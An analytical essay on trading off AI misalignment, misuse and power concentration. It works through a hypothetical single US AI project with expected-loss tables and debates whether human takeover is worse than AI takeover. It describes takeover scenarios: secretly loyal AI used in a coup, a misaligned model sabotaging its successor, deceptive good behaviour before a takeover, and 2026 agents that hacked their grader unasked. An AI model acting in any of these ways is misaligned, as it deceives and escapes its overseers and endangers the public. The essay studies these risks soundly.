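# How to weigh misalignment, misuse and power concentration when measures against them conflict

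## The three risks and why measures against them collide

Researchers and policymakers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence mostly sort its dangers into misalignment, misuse and power concentration. Each could do harm on the scale of a country or the whole world, and each has its own proposed remedies. Some remedies for one risk make another worse. A rule that keeps the strongest AI systems away from terrorists also keeps them away from nearly everyone else, and the few who still have them gain a great deal of power. Anyone deciding on such a rule needs a way to tell which risk should count for more.

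Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The main reason to fear it is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal has a motive to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this argument as credible, though not yet established. The outcome they fear is AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain lasting control over humanity. Windows on Theory's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* retells a takeover story from the forecast AI 2027. A company uses each of its models to help build and align the next, and the models become more powerful and less trustworthy until a badly misaligned one secretly makes sure that its successor is worse. A much milder real case came in 2026, when a swarm of AI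 agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, cites this episode, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons for slowing AI development.

Misuse means that people use AI to cause large-scale harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. A small group that wants to release a dangerous pathogen may already be able to get the materials and equipment, as Windows on Theory observes. It lacks the know-how, which a capable AI model could supply. With nuclear weapons, the physical obstacles remain however good the advice is. The same essay predicts that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers in the long run, but that there will first be a risky period in which attackers adopt it faster.

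Power concentration means that a small group of people uses AI to gain largely unchecked control over others. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes how a coup might work. Insiders at an AI company train a system to be secretly loyal to them. That system helps build later ones and passes the loyalty on, the army eventually deploys its descendants, and the insiders use them to seize the government. Earlier plotters needed soldiers who would go along, but these insiders would not. When one person or a small group gains lasting control over a country or the world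 in this way, it is usually called human takeover, the counterpart of AI takeover.

### Where the measures collide

Many of the conflicts arise because some risks are a reason to keep AI in a few trusted hands, while others are a reason to spread it more widely. Windows on Theory calls this tension control versus distribution.

Restricting access is the clearest example of a measure that reduces misuse but can concentrate power. If a government lets only vetted organizations use the strongest models, would-be attackers lose a tool, but the vetted organizations gain a capability that the press, the courts and their competitors lack. Amodei tries to limit that side effect in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants governments to be able to block a model's release on only four grounds: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could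 speed up the other three. He also wants protections against political favoritism.

Releasing a model's weights, by contrast, makes it harder for a few companies or officials to monopolize AI but easier for people to misuse it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

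Much alignment research aims at AI that tries to do what its designers or users want. Success lowers the risk of misalignment, but it also gives operators an obedient workforce, which an aspiring dictator could use to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore speak of an "AGI alignment dilemma" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outdoes humans at virtually all intellectual work). Developers could train AI systems to refuse orders when they detect signs of a power grab. Windows on Theory rejects that as the main defense, partly because a model on a classified network has too little information about the world to determine what it is taking part in, and partly because its author does not want AI systems making such decisions at all.

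Slowing down gives developers more time for safety work. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. But slowing down could also lose the lead to an autocracy, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI could let authoritarian governments repress their citizens at unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power among nations. Amodei had acknowledged this tension earlier, in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he favored export controls as a partial solution because holding back a rival preserves a lead without making developers rush. How much losing the lead would matter is disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds no demonstration of how a small advantage on a frontier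 model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. A pause could also concentrate power at home by keeping today's leading companies ahead. Windows on Theory compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb.

Many measures cause no such conflict. 80,000 Hours points out that audits that check whether anyone has tampered with a model's goals help against both secret loyalties and misalignment. Early detection of viruses is useful whether they are natural or engineered. The only question about these measures is their cost. Other measures conflict within a single risk. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, makes it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

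### One supervised national project

Merging frontier AI development causes nearly all of these conflicts at once, so it is a good running example. Suppose the United States combines the frontier work of its leading AI companies into one national project. The companies pool their computing power, the government guards the model weights, and a council of officials and company executives supervises the work.

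The US government has not done this, but Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering a stake in the industry. In July, Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, quoted a BBC report that President Trump planned to discuss a stake with the heads of AI companies. A stake would fall far short of a merger. Ackerman (2026) argues for going much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any move in that direction.

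Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how a single project would affect each risk. The clearest gain is less racing among Western companies, which should reduce misalignment because developers who fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on safety. But this gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other, regulation could slow separate companies too, and rivals sometimes improve safety by scrutinizing each other's systems.

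Centralization probably reduces misuse as well, because model weights would be better protected against theft. A single project gives attackers fewer security systems to breach and can draw on the government's best defenses. But it is also a richer target, and serious attacks might start earlier. Forethought therefore expects centralization to do more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal weights and would have a stronger motive.

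Merging the American projects could widen or narrow the country's lead over China. Pooled computing power might widen it, and a country with a wide lead can pause at the dangerous moment without being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A government that had sold the merger to the public as the way to beat China would also find it hard to stop.

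A single Western AI project would almost certainly increase power concentration. No Western competitor with similar expertise would be left to detect a secret loyalty in the project's systems. People outside the project would get weaker AI, since nobody would be competing to sell them something better. The project would also grow closer to the government than several companies could, if only because the president's attention would not be divided among them.

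Supervision is supposed to contain all this, but 80,000 Hours has written a fictional scenario, "Project Fortress", in which it fails. A council oversees all US AI development, and the leading company, Apex, holds three of its nine seats and provides its security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal is quietly dropped, so Apex's executives get their way without a coup. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows a weakness in the design, because the supervisors depend on the company they supervise for their information. Forethought considers safeguards such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or barring the project from political lobbying. These would help, but they would rest on policy rather than competition,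 so a powerful project could more easily get them reversed.

In the note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that centralization would be net bad because of power concentration, but they stress how unsure they are. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and accept that the other risks might outweigh power concentration. They also think the gap between a well-designed and a badly designed project matters more than the choice between one project and several.

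### Disputed categories

The three categories are conventions, and other researchers divide the risks differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count a dictatorship built with obedient AI as misuse, whereas under the definitions above it is power concentration.

Richard Ngo, in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one amounts to giving it a task, and what follows looks much like an AI acting on its own. The technical work also overlaps. Monitoring what users ask for takes much the same tools as monitoring what models do, and detecting a model that will suddenly turn on its makers resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in the model.

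Ngo thinks that who the actor is matters more for governance. Fear of terrorists with bioweapons is a reason to keep model weights closed. But state militaries probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and states will have strong AI whether or not anyone publishes weights, so open models might mainly help defend against them. He suggests the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately, no matter who leads it. People worry about AI spreading too widely if they fear small coalitions, and about centralization if they fear large ones.

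Some researchers combine the risks differently, treating AI takeover as a form of power concentration in which AI systems rule instead of a small group of people. This fits if a single system dominates, but less well if humans lose power to many AI systems and it is spread among them.

A classification for weighing risks has to put each bad outcome in only one category, so that the same coup isn't counted as both misuse and power concentration. It also has to separate outcomes that a measure pushes in opposite directions, and outcomes that differ in how bad they are or how long they last. By that standard, Ngo is right about size, because the single project weakens small coalitions and strengthens a large one, and the word "misuse" doesn't show this unless one specifies the misuser. His single category is less suited to a choice that trades some risk of rule by AI for some risk of rule by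 a few people. If those two outcomes are not equally bad, they need separate categories, even when the same engineers work against both.

### What a weighing needs

Choosing between the single project and separate companies takes estimates of four quantities, plus an answer to the question of who does the estimating.

The first question is how likely each outcome is if nobody adopts the measure. Forecasts and expert surveys address this directly. Tests of AI systems provide evidence about misuse and misalignment, since researchers can check whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or deceives the people evaluating it. These tests reveal less about power concentration, which depends on people and institutions, so estimates of that risk have to rely more on the record of coups and democratic decline.

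Severity is the share of the future's value that would be lost if the outcome happened. If AI takeover counts as 1, a dictatorship that destroys half as much value counts as 0.5. No experiment can settle these numbers, so the evidence is mostly moral and philosophical argument, along with some history of what tyrants did when nobody could stop them.

Recoverability is the chance that a civilization regains its earlier prospects after a disaster or a seizure of power. Historical evidence is most useful for estimating this, because it shows what happened after plagues and wars and how autocracies ended. But 80,000 Hours gives reason to be careful with this evidence, because AI could remove two limits on past rulers. They needed workers and soldiers, which is why strikes and uprisings have worked, and they eventually died. Automation could end their dependence on workers and soldiers, and a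 government run by AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values indefinitely.

Weighing a measure also requires estimating its marginal risk reduction, which is how much the measure changes a risk, as opposed to how large the risk is. If the single project would barely affect a danger, that danger should have little influence on the decision about the project, even if it is enormous. Evidence about these effects is the scarcest because nobody has run such a project. Analysts reason from incentives, as Forethought does, or from rough precedents such as emergency powers. Engineers can, however, test some technical safeguards in advance.

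Who decides affects all the other estimates, because the people making them may stand to gain from the result. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself when Amodei, who proposes slowing the race, runs the company that is winning it. This conflict of interest does not make his proposal wrong, but it is a reason to get estimates from others as well. Two kinds of evidence can help in judging how far to discount such advice: studies of self-serving judgment and the record of what officials have done with powers they promised to give back.

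## Comparing measures by how much they change expected loss

The most direct way to weigh the three risks against one another is to estimate how much a measure changes expected loss. The expected loss from an outcome is its probability times its severity. If AI takeover has a 10% chance and a severity of 1, it contributes 0.10, a tenth of what an AI takeover would destroy. For a measure that changes several risks at once, the overall effect is:

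change in expected loss = sum over all outcomes of (change in probability × severity)

The change in probability is the chance of the outcome with the measure minus the chance without it, so a negative total means the measure does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it. The sum treats the outcomes as mutually exclusive and their severities as fixed. If a measure also made an outcome less bad, for example by leaving people a better chance of ousting a dictator, we would need to multiply probability by severity both with and without the measure, then subtract the second product from the first.

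The size of a risk doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only because no measure can remove more risk than there is. Suppose one danger has a 20% chance of occurring and another, equally severe, has a 4% chance. A measure that cuts the larger risk to 19% but doubles the smaller one to 8% does harm on balance. So even if misalignment is the greatest danger, it doesn't follow that every measure against it is worth adopting.

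### The single project in numbers

The numbers below for the single national project are invented, and only the arithmetic matters.

| Outcome | Chance without the project | Chance with the project | Severity | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 8% | 1 | −0.020 |
| Misuse catastrophe | 5% | 4% | 0.1 | −0.001 |
| Human takeover | 5% | 8% | s | +0.03s |

The total is −0.021 + 0.03s, where s is the severity of human takeover. The project lowers expected loss only if s is below the break-even value of 0.7. It lowers expected loss by 0.006 if human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, and raises it by 0.009 if the two are equally bad.

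A break-even value is useful because people can disagree about s and still agree about the project. On these numbers, people who put s at 0.2 and 0.6 should both favor the project, while people who put it at 0.65 and 0.75 should choose differently. Views on s fall on both sides of the threshold. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* makes a case for values above 1, arguing that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

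The example also shows why reducing the largest risk isn't always the best choice. If s = 0.8, then without the project AI takeover contributes 0.10 to expected loss and human takeover contributes 0.04. But the project still raises expected loss slightly, by 0.003, because it adds more to the loss from human takeover than it removes from the loss from AI takeover.

Other inputs have break-even values too. If s is 0.5, for instance, the project is worth having as long as it adds less than 4.2 percentage points to the chance of human takeover. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of the guesses matter most:

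| Assumption changed | Break-even value of s |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Strong checks on the project: human takeover rises by 1 point, not 3 | 2.10 |
| Weak checks: human takeover rises by 6 points | 0.35 |
| AI takeover falls by half a point, not 2 | 0.20 |
| AI takeover rises by 1 point, because China speeds up | None: the project does harm at any s |
| The alternative is regulating separate companies, which already cuts AI takeover to 9% | 0.37 |
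| A misuse catastrophe is as bad as AI takeover | 1.00 |

Whether the project helps against misuse hardly matters in this example. Leaving misuse out moves the break-even value only from 0.70 to 0.67, and the misuse estimate becomes important only for people who think a misuse catastrophe would be several times worse than the example assumes. The project's design matters much more, as Forethought's researchers also believe.

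The alternative also matters, because a measure that looks better than doing nothing can look worse than a milder measure that captures half the benefit. This is much of why Forethought leans against centralization. Given what regulation could achieve and how China would probably react, Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do little about AI takeover, which puts their view close to the row with a break-even value of 0.20, or even the one below it. They say they have not modeled the trade-off, so these numbers illustrate their reasoning rather than reconstruct it.

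### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

So far the question has been whether to adopt a particular measure. Funders and researchers often face a different one, which is where another dollar or another year of work would do the most good. Many of them use a framework with three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a research project that later became the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* writes out the formula, which in plain words is:

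good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar buys. A million dollars doubles the budget of a field that spends a million a year, but adds only a tenth of a percent to the budget of a field that spends a billion. Multiplying the three factors cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving what a funder wants to know, which is how much good an extra dollar would do.

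All three factors are necessary. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives aging as an example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from it in some way, and very few institutes study how to prevent it. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard, so extra money might achieve little.

Neglectedness matters because people take the best opportunities first, so those who come later get less done. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, explains how steep this decline should be. A field might have ten problems that take about 1 unit of work each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100, with no tendency for the harder ones to be more valuable. Solving the first ten takes about 10 units, the next ten about 100 and the last ten about 1,000, so each group brings about the same benefit for ten times the work of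 the group before. Returns are then roughly logarithmic, which means that each doubling of total resources achieves about as much as the last, and one more worker in a field thirty times smaller achieves about thirty times as much.

The result holds even if researchers don't know which problems are best. Cotton-Barratt also modeled a field in which people work on everything in parallel. In a version with 100 problems, the return on extra work after 1,000 units was about a quarter of the return after 200 units. The logarithmic rule predicts a fifth. The rule assumes that difficulties span several orders of magnitude and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. It becomes unreliable near the beginning and end of a field.

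People disagree about how much weight neglectedness should get. In 80,000 Hours' scoring system, importance can vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and tractability by four, though *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability varies by only two or three in practice. If that is right, a small field will often look like a good place to work even when nobody knows how to make progress in it. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours itself adds the condition that others must be neglecting the problem for bad reasons. A field may also be empty because people looked into it and found nothing useful to do.

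### The neglectedness argument for work on coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a country. They argue that there is a strong case for working to prevent such coups even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people do this work.

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations who work on AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants for the problem, worth $4 million. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* similarly names three groups and some scattered work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety as a whole, 600 of them in technical research. If "a few dozen" means 36,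 the AI safety field is about thirty times as large.

Suppose that human takeover is as likely as AI takeover but a tenth as bad, and that doubling the effort on either would remove the same share of the risk. With logarithmic returns, an extra person working on coups reduces risk thirty times as much as one working on AI takeover, and so does three times as much good. If human takeover is only half as likely, as in the invented example, the advantage shrinks to one and a half times, so the claim still holds on these assumptions.

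The head counts are rough and could be too low or too high. One reader of the growth analysis noticed that its estimates for past years rise with each revision, and inferred that the current total could be 50 to 100% too low. A higher total would strengthen the case for work on preventing coups. But the 1,100 include 50 people at the European AI Office and eight at Forethought, which studies coups. Counting only the 600 technical researchers reduces the advantage of coup prevention from threefold to about 1.7-fold.

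How fast returns diminish matters more than the head count. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 used a much flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent raised to the power 0.375. A field thirty times smaller then offers returns only about 3.6 times higher, which does not make up for a tenfold difference in severity, so work on coups is worth roughly a third as much as work on AI takeover. The two would be equally valuable at an exponent of about 0.68, compared with 1 under the logarithmic rule. GiveWell's curve may well be wrong for AI research, but nobody has measured the right one, and research on coups is so new that it falls in the range where Cotton-Barratt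 warns the logarithmic rule may fail.

The comparison also depends on how broadly each field is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and the claim compares a narrow topic, coups, with the whole of AI safety. In the growth analysis, the organizations classed under AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned) have 11 full-time workers in total. That count omits control research at the big companies, but it shows that parts of misalignment work can look as neglected as work on coups. Many lawyers, officials and academics also already work to prevent the abuse of power in general. The framework usually leaves such indirect effort out of neglectedness and lowers the tractability estimate instead, so assuming equal tractability may overrate work on coups.

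Some of this work could also do harm. 80,000 Hours warns that publicizing how a small group could seize power may give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which everyone tries to act before their rivals. For now, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, unless they are well placed to help. The small number of people working on the problem is therefore not enough reason to add more, since someone with poor judgment could make it worse. The strongest argument for the work is probably that so few people have tried anything that even a modest project can show whether the problem is tractable.

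The claim is reasonable but uncertain. It justifies some more work on preventing coups, especially on safeguards that are hard to abuse, such as audits for secret loyalties. It doesn't imply that the average AI safety researcher should switch to this work.

Neglect also doesn't settle whether to adopt a measure that lowers one risk and raises another. The calculation for the single project doesn't include the number of people studying coups. At s = 0.1, the project lowers expected loss by 0.018, and it would have to add 21 points to the chance of human takeover before it did more harm than good. Someone who accepts the "tenth as bad" premise could therefore spend a career on preventing coups and, without contradiction, support a project that makes them more likely. Under the same premise, a measure against coups that added one point to the risk of AI takeover would have to take more than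 ten points off the risk of human takeover to lower expected loss, however few people were working on preventing coups.

The essay *Evaluation Frameworks* explains that importance, neglectedness and tractability are a proxy for the marginal impact of an investment. For a particular measure, one can estimate that impact directly, so the proxy is unnecessary.

Neglect can still affect the project indirectly, since a field that few people have explored may contain safeguards that take little effort. Forethought believes that countermeasures could make the risk of coups very low if work on them starts now. If safeguards kept the rise in human takeover to one point, the project would be worth having even for someone who thought rule by a few people was twice as bad as rule by AI. In the same study, Forethought advises governments to protect any centralized project against coups, and to avoid centralizing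 at all unless other risks make it necessary. Applying that condition means comparing the project with its best alternative.

### Objections and replies

Because the formula multiplies probability by severity, a remote possibility can outweigh everything else if it is bad enough. Suppose someone adds a future of mass suffering to the example, gives it a severity of 100 and guesses that the project raises its chance by 0.03 percentage points. This adds 0.03 to expected loss, more than the project's combined reduction in expected loss from AI takeover and misuse. Philosophers call the willingness to accept whatever such calculations imply "fanaticism".

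Measuring severity as a share of the future's value limits this problem, because nothing can destroy more than all of it, unless we count futures that are worse than nothing. But the problem returns when we compare these losses with ordinary costs. In 80,000 Hours' table of equivalents, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million scores as high as saving 100,000 years of healthy life every year. Anyone who accepts that equivalence could use a very small probability to justify a very expensive measure.

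80,000 Hours rejects its own scores' implication that some problems are 10,000 times as pressing as others, partly because an extreme score may be a mistake that nobody has noticed. It starts by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective and departs from that assumption only as far as the evidence warrants. On this approach, the 0.03 points would shrink almost to nothing because nothing supports them, while the estimate that a merger reduces racing would shrink less because it has a plausible mechanism. This seems the right way to treat such entries, but no formula determines how far to shrink a guess, so someone who dislikes a conclusion can always shrink the estimates behind it until it no longer holds.

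An uncertain effect on probability still has an average, which partly answers the many people who object more broadly that all these effects are guesses. Forethought can't tell whether the single project would raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. If the project has an even chance of cutting that risk by five points or raising it by one, the average is a cut of two points, as in the original example. Ignoring the effect would amount to setting it at zero, which is also a guess. Even without numbers, anyone who accepts or rejects the project acts on some view of how the risks compare.

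But this reply only goes so far. The break-even values above run from 0.20 to 2.10, which covers nearly every view people hold about s, and in one case the project does harm whatever s is. So the calculation cannot settle whether to build the project, but it does show that the first questions to study are how China would react and whether checks on the project would hold. 80,000 Hours is similarly cautious about its own scores. It is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when their scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100, and it calls a difference of three points or fewer a close call. By that standard, the threefold advantage of work on coups is a close call.

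Another objection is that the sum leaves out rights and legitimacy. Forethought's study of coups calls an AI-enabled coup "wholly illegitimate", which criticizes how someone gains power as well as what happens afterward. The usual reply is to include such wrongs in the severity, s. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves, so even a kind dictator who kept everyone rich would destroy something important. People who hold these views can choose a higher s.

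Raising s accounts for the injustice only if a takeover happens. The project might wrong people even if it never led to one, for example by letting an unelected council make decisions that affect everybody. One could add this wrong to the sum as a certain loss, but at s = 0.5 it would have to exceed 0.006, or 0.6% of everything that an AI takeover would destroy, to change the result. If the future is very long, hardly any injustice done to people now would be that large, so including rights in the sum comes close to ignoring them.

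Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to treat legitimacy as a limit on what a government may do, rather than as one more loss to add up. A government might rule out any project that the legislature hasn't authorized or that the courts can't review, and then use expected loss to choose among the remaining options. Such a limit could sometimes exclude the option with the lowest risk of catastrophe. How much risk that would add depends on the same disputed probabilities as the rest of the calculation.

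## Whether rule by a few people would be worse than rule by AI

In the invented example of the single project, the conclusion reverses when human takeover is 0.7 times as bad as AI takeover. One reason to think the true figure is lower is that even a cruel dictator is human and probably wants other people around. Tom Davidson makes the case for a value above 1, though he only leans toward that view. He wrote Forethought's essay on human takeover, which he first posted as rough notes in January 2025.

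### Davidson's argument

Davidson first argues that current AI models behave better than most people by ordinary human standards, because they are more patient, more honest and less selfish. This is a result of their training. Evolution favored selfishness in people whenever they could get away with it, and daily life still rewards some of it, because nobody can watch a person all the time or read their thoughts. Developers, by contrast, reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor what the models do and much of their reasoning.

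There is a little experimental evidence for this. One reader of Forethought's original post collected studies in which language models played economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human participants. Other models did worse. When successive generations of AI agents could donate to one another, those running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet built cooperative communities, while those running on GPT-4o ended up giving nothing. These models are old now, and the same reader pointed out that they had no money at stake, so they lost nothing by being generous.

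How bad a takeover would be depends on the person or AI that actually seizes power, not on the average person or AI, and either would probably be worse than average. An AI takeover would mean that the AI's developers had failed at something important. A person who seizes power is more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, the traits psychologists call the "dark triad".

How bad rule by a few people or by AI could be depends on how widely the rulers' values might vary. Human values vary less, since most people want familiar things such as love, friendship and games. Nobody knows what future AI systems will want, so the results of AI rule could range from excellent to worthless, and the worst case is worse than under human rulers.

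### The selection effect in numbers

Suppose we score each possible ruler by the share of the future's potential value that would survive under their rule. Here are 100 imaginary people and 100 imaginary AI systems:

| Score | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The average AI is better than the average person. But if only rulers who score 0.4 or less would seize power, that leaves ten people who all score 0.3 and forty AI systems that average 0.2, so AI takeover is worse on average than human takeover. If the future would have kept all its value without a takeover, human takeover loses 0.7 of that value and AI takeover loses 0.8, which makes s about 0.88 (0.7/0.8).

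Davidson uses a cut-off like this and then says it isn't quite right. Whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their long-term goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI with admirable goals might take over to achieve them. A takeover is therefore strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI obedient, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values.

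In the example, suppose that all the AI systems scoring 0 would seize power, along with half of those scoring 0.4 and a fifth of those scoring 0.9. Their average score becomes 0.35. The human average is just as sensitive to such assumptions. If two of the ten would-be dictators are sadists whose rule would be worse than an empty universe, and we score them at −1, the average drops to 0.04.

| Assumption | AI that takes over | Person who takes over | s |
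|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off at 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Disobedience loosely tied to bad values | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| Disobedience unrelated to values | 0.62 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| Strict cut-off, but two of the ten people are sadists | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.20 |

The result also depends on what the takeover replaces. If people would have realized only 0.6 of the future's value without a takeover, the strict cut-off gives losses of 0.3 and 0.4, and s falls to 0.75. One commenter on Forethought's post found it embarrassing how little people had thought about whether a typical future under human control would be good. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson similarly says that many ordinary coups did limited harm because the governments they overthrew were already bad, whereas a coup in the United States would destroy much more.

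### Cruelty, competence and alien goals

The main reason to expect the worst human rulers to be worse than the worst AI is that some people want others to suffer, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals would have no such wish, and developers will try not to train it to have one. But many tyrants were brutal because they feared losing power or wanted other people's land and labor. Davidson accepts that someone with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

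He also gives competence a lot of weight, because an AI able to take over the world would be clever enough to avoid enormous blunders, such as mishandling a threat or a dangerous new technology. But he admits that a person who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Anyone who seizes the world with AI will have that advice, so competence counts against human rulers only if they ignore it.

A misaligned AI might want something with no value to anyone. Davidson doubts this because he thinks people and AI systems divide the world into much the same concepts. A critic replied that neural networks often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, such as a network that was supposed to identify tumors but learned to identify the measuring rulers in the pictures. Another reader objected that this shows AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, not unintelligible ones, and the critic conceded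 having no strong evidence that the goals would be unintelligible. But that concession does little to support Davidson's view, because a goal such as filling the universe with measuring rulers can be easy to understand and still be worthless.

Davidson's own biggest reservation is about training. He expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, scored by computer. This training rewards drives like making steady progress, using resources well and finishing on time, and an AI that took over with only those drives might do nothing worthwhile with the future. He still expects such systems to create a good deal of value, because they would also get some training in good character. In 2026, AI agents tried to hack the program grading them, which is a reason to take his reservation more seriously than he did.

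It also suggests that developers could train a programming agent inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grade how it treats them. Davidson thinks this would make a takeover less likely, and less bad if it happened.

### The case for preferring human takeover

Several critics disagree with Davidson and think AI takeover would be worse than human takeover. One commenter, after reading his arguments, thought human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. The commenter recalled that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often discussed the question, and that various people who had considered it reached the same conclusion.

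Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Alignment might be easy enough if developers only trained models to imitate human text and added a little training in good behavior, but Hubinger expected them to rely much more on rewarding models for results. Another commenter went further, arguing that a capable AI with bad goals has every reason to behave well until it can take over, so good behavior in training is almost no evidence about its goals. If this is right, the first step of Davidson's argument fails, because the good behavior of today's models is no evidence about the values of an AI that could seize the world.

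Critics also argue that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to kill everyone, since hardly any competent human wants that. One reply was that no human has ever had enough power to test this claim. Hitler needed the cooperation of the people around him, and he might have killed nearly everyone if he could have replaced them with AI systems he liked better. A critic answered that most of what people want, whether love or submission, they want from other people, and that survivors under a tyrant still have some chance of a better future. The point about survivors seems stronger, though it depends on how long the regime would last, and the history of autocracies offers some evidence about that.

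Another commenter suggested that a dictator would ruin only the nearby part of the universe, because few power-hungry people care what happens in other galaxies. But a selfish ruler might want those galaxies as fuel, and a zealous one might want to impose the same way of life everywhere.

Seth Herd makes the most optimistic case for human rulers. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Herd and a writer called cousin_it debate what happens if superintelligent AI obeys a single person. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd argues that power corrupted past rulers because they had to fight to keep it and their advisers lied to them. A ruler with no rivals and an honest AI adviser would face neither problem. Since most people wish others well at least slightly, and such a ruler would give up almost nothing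 by being generous, Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%.

Cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrific to the Congolese. A ruler who didn't need anyone's labor might have no use for people and might prefer to create new creatures. An AI adviser might not help either, because rulers like to be agreed with and could order an AI that agrees with them. Herd answers that greed and incompetence caused most of the historical suffering, and that neither would remain. One of the historical examples is Russian serfdom, which Herd knows about only from asking AI models.

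Herd is right that history contains no ruler with this much security. That weakens the historical evidence against such rulers but isn't evidence in their favor, and 90–99% is far too confident for a claim about a kind of ruler nobody has observed. Herd also says the question is too uncertain to bet the future on. The essay mainly compares a single project with giving powerful AI to everyone, rather than with AI takeover, so one can reject its conclusion about the single project and still take its view of human nature as a reason for a lower s.

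The good behavior of current AI models doesn't show that an AI takeover would be mild, and an AI's disobedience to its makers doesn't show that it would destroy everything. Nobody has measured how widely the values of future AI systems will vary, or how often an AI that learns to disobey also learns bad values. It is therefore better to estimate s as a range that includes values above and below 0.7.

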